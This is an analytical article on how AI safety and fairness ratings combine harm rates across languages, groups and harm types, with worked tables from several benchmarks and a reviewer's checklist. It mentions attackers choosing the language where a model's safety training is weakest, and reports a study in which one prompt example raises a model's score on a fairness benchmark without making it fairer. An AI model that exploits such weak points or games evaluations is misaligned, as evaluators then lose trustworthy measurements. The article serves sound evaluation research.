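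The worst-group rate alone is most useful for approving a release when the danger is deliberate misuse, because an attacker can pick the language in which the model is weakest. After the safety training by Neuwinger and colleagues, Apertus-8B complied with 1.4% of harmful requests on average and Llama-3.1-8B with 2.0%. In Zulu, the worst language for both, the rates were 9.7% and 6.4%, so Llama ranks higher on the worst-group rate. Another option is to set a ceiling on the worst-group rate and rank the models that pass by their average. With a ceiling of 10%, both models pass and Apertus ranks higher, but with a ceiling of 8%, only Llama passes.

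### A calculation with published rates

The ten-language study by Zhang and colleagues has enough detail for a full calculation on one model family, Grok. Half of its 16 configurations were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The table compares the reasoning and non-reasoning models on harmful requests in English and Bengali, Grok's worst and best languages overall.

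| | Grok without reasoning | Grok with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 10.0% |
| Bengali | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 27.1% | 8.4% |
| Gap | 16.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Equivalent rate, p = 2 | 28.3% | 8.6% |
| Equivalent rate, p = 4 | 30.3% | 8.8% |
| Worst-group rate | 35.4% | 10.0% |

The reasoning models have the lower rate in both languages, and they win on every other row too.

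Sampling error can't explain the difference. Each percentage is based on about 25,200 responses, which would give a margin of error of at most 0.6 points if the responses were independent. The responses aren't independent, because they all come from the same 315 prompts. But even if each prompt counted as a single observation, the English rates would be 35.4% ± 5.3 points and 10.0% ± 3.3 points. The equivalent rates are also far apart, and their margins of error are no larger.

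The order is less stable for the three moderation systems Sabadin and colleagues tested. The next table uses the share of harmless cases each system flagged in English, Arabic and Hindi in Latin script, weighting each language equally.

| | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | PolyGuard | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Arabic, Hindi | 52.7, 4.3, 0.0% | 41.3, 43.4, 22.7% | 60.7, 69.0, 56.7% | |
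| Average | 19.0% | 35.8% | 62.1% | Keyword list |
| Equivalent rate, p = 2 | 30.5% | 37.0% | 62.3% | Keyword list |
| Equivalent rate, p = 4 | 40.0% | 38.7% | 62.8% | Qwen3Guard |
| Worst-group rate | 52.7% | 43.4% | 69.0% | Qwen3Guard |
| Gap | 52.7 points | 20.7 points | 12.3 points | PolyGuard |

The keyword list and Qwen3Guard swap ranks at a p of about 3.4. The weights also matter. If English speakers made up more than about 73% of users, with the rest split evenly between the other two languages, Qwen3Guard would have the lower average too.

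The gap ranks PolyGuard first, although PolyGuard flags more harmless cases than the other two in every language. The gap does no better on missed hate. PolyGuard misses the least hate in every language and the keyword list misses the most, yet both have a gap of 39.3 points.

The keyword list is not a good product at any value of p, because it catches none of the hate in Arabic or Hindi. A tester who published only over-blocking scores would still recommend it to most readers.

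Small samples limit what a tester can conclude from any of these scores. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 in the other five languages: 5 in Tagalog, 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, and, by implication, 7 in each of the remaining two. The average rate is 7.8%, the equivalent rate is 8.6% at p = 2 and 9.2% at p = 4, and the worst-group rate is 10.7%.

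The 95% interval is 5.5% to 19.7% for Swahili and Bengali, and 2.9% to 14.7% for Tagalog. The data therefore can't show which of the five languages is worst, or whether they differ at all, but they do show that English is safer than the five taken together. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 770 tests.

Suppose a regulator set a ceiling of 12%. All six measured rates are below it, but the one-sided upper limit for Swahili and Bengali is 18%, so the tester couldn't certify the model. If the measured rates stayed the same, certification would take about 1,600 prompts in each of those languages.

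### Ratings that average over harms

Published ratings usually have to combine different harms as well as different groups. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, do this by weighting each area of use by how much damage a biased answer could do. They tested eight models on 12 datasets. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3, education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. Each dataset gives a score s between 0 and 1, where higher is fairer, and the overall score is

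HALF = 100 · (w₁·s₁ + … + wₙ·sₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Mekky and colleagues report that these weights change the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth. However, the unweighted scores they publish don't match the averages of their dataset scores. GPT-4.1's 12 dataset scores average 48.6, not the published 60.3, which puts it fifth with or without the weights. When the averages are recalculated, the weights only move o4-mini above GPT-4.1-mini into second place and the smallest Llama model above the largest into seventh.

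The number of datasets in each area partly undoes the weights. General chatbots have two datasets, each with a weight of 1, and education has one with a weight of 2, so a "mild" area counts as much as a "moderate" one. Medicine has two datasets and counts twice as much as law, although both are "severe".

Poor results for a single group have a limited effect on a HALF score. Each dataset score already combines the results for different groups, and even a drop from 1 to 0 on a severe dataset lowers the HALF score by only 11 points. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets, which tests for differences by gender, ethnicity and age, and still finished ahead of three models. The formula also leaves out any dataset on which a model has no result. If GPT-4.1 had no result on that mental health dataset, its score would rise from 47.6 to 52.3, just enough to overtake DeepSeek V3.

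Higher inequality aversion would change which model ranks first. The table uses each dataset's shortfall from a perfect score, in percent, as the harm and applies the corrected formula with HALF's weights. The arithmetic is the same as for harm rates across groups, although these shortfalls are on tasks.

| Harm exponent (p) | Claude 4 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (HALF's own rule) | 39.5 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
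| 2 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| infinity | 72 | 79 | 63 |

Claude 4 leads at p = 1 and p = 2, but GPT-4.1-mini leads at p = 4 because it has no very bad result on any dataset. o4-mini drops from second at p = 1 to third at p = 2.

A fairness rating that measures only the differences between groups can favor inaccurate models, because a model that is wrong about nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. On HALF's legal cases, for example, the three Llama models score 0.75 to 0.78 for fairness, far above the other five models, but their accuracy scores are 12% to 25%, against 46% to 60% for the closed models.

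A severity weight can also lose its effect when a tester converts every result to the same scale. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) scores responses to security-related requests in English and Korean. Each request has its own list of harmful details, weighted from 1 to 3. The score is the total weight of the details the response reveals divided by the total weight of the list. A response that reveals everything on a list of minor details therefore scores the same as one that reveals everything on a list of critical ones. The weights affect the score only when details on the same list have different weights.

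ImpactBench avoids some of these problems by reporting separate pass rates for showing good behaviour and avoiding harmful behaviour. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that it checks simulated conversations for 460 kinds of good behaviour and 349 kinds of harmful behaviour. The ten models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. A single combined score would have hidden how much more the models differed in avoiding harm, where the spread between them was 38.6 points, than in good behaviour, where it was 15.9 points.

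In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues say that the project doesn't name a best model or impose a single weighting, though its website shows a ranking based on all the behaviours together. They found that rankings shifted between benchmarks, between age groups and with different weightings, so a one-place difference means little.

In ImpactBench, too, a poor result for one group cannot by itself give a model a low score. Readers can filter the results by teenage or adult users, and the overall differences between the two are modest. But the models were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try for themselves than to offer them to adults. That difference nearly disappears in an average over hundreds of behaviours, so a reader worried about teenagers has to look at the individual behaviours.

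### Ratings that depend on one difference

In some ratings, a single group can determine the result. *Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has models write testimonials for 3,520 invented students. The students vary in gender and across four ethnicities, which the model can infer only from the name. GovTech measures the style and content of the testimonials and estimates how much each demographic characteristic changes them. Each fairness measure is the largest statistically significant effect, and lower is better.

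One group's difference is therefore enough to give a model a low fairness score. But the score can understate the gap between two groups, because this kind of analysis compares each group with a reference group. If one group's testimonials were 0.2 more positive than the reference group's and another's were 0.2 less positive, the gap between them would be 0.4, but the largest effect would be 0.2. The score also excludes effects that aren't statistically significant, so a model whose testimonials vary erratically could score well because the variation obscures the differences between groups.

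The fairness score also has little influence on the leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they refuse harmful requests. In the June 2026 results, the model with the worst fairness score (0.92, compared with an average of 0.28) ranked 16th of 58, ahead of a model with a perfect score of 0, which ranked 26th. GovTech publishes its three main scores side by side, so readers can see these differences in fairness if they look beyond the ranking.

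*FairStress*, released by the research institute Ai2 in October 2026, tests whether models treat two candidates equally in 300 scenarios such as hiring and rationing medicine. After the model chooses, the test presents an argument for the other candidate, for example that a senior leader prefers them. Under this definition, a fair model is equally hard to talk out of a well-supported decision whichever group benefits. The models behaved almost symmetrically when the prompts contained no demographic information, and less so as the candidates' identities became more explicit.

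Ai2's definition of fairness counts a model as unfair if it treats any one group differently, but not if it fails every group equally. A model that abandoned the better candidate half the time regardless of identity would count as fair, even though it would be useless for hiring. Ai2 acknowledges that its definition is based on equality and that others are possible, such as one that favours a minority candidate because of past discrimination. Buyers also need to know how often each model picks the better candidate and sticks to that choice.

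Fairness tests can also become less informative once developers know them. Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes, from 79.9% to 99.0% by putting a single example in the prompt. They found this didn't make the model fairer. BBQ is one of HALF's 12 datasets, but its weight is so low that a perfect result adds less than 4 points.

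### A checklist for someone else's rating

Anyone with the published formula and the per-group results can check most of a rating with a spreadsheet.

- Is the quantity a harm or a good? Halve the best-served group's harm rate and recalculate. If the score gets worse, the rating either measures only spread or treats harm as if it were income.
- Which way does the parameter push? Set the aversion very high. An equivalent harm rate should approach the highest group rate, and if it approaches the lowest, the formula is backwards.
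- What are the weights? Look for weights on harms as well as groups, and count how many tests each category contains. Check what happens when a result is missing.
- How many groups are there, and how many responses for each? Millions of test cases can come from a few hundred scenarios, as in FairStress. Check which groups are absent, too. Over four of the languages in the ten-language study, Grok's worst-group rate is 22.0%, but without English it would be 15.4%.
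- Does the rating show the level of harm beside its spread? Look for the average or the highest rate next to any gap or inequality index.
- Would the ranking survive a different p? Recalculate the scores at p = 1, 2 and 4 and compare the highest rates. If the order changes, find the switching point and decide whether the extra weight it puts on the worst-off group seems reasonable. If the publisher doesn't release the rate for each group, nobody else can do this check.
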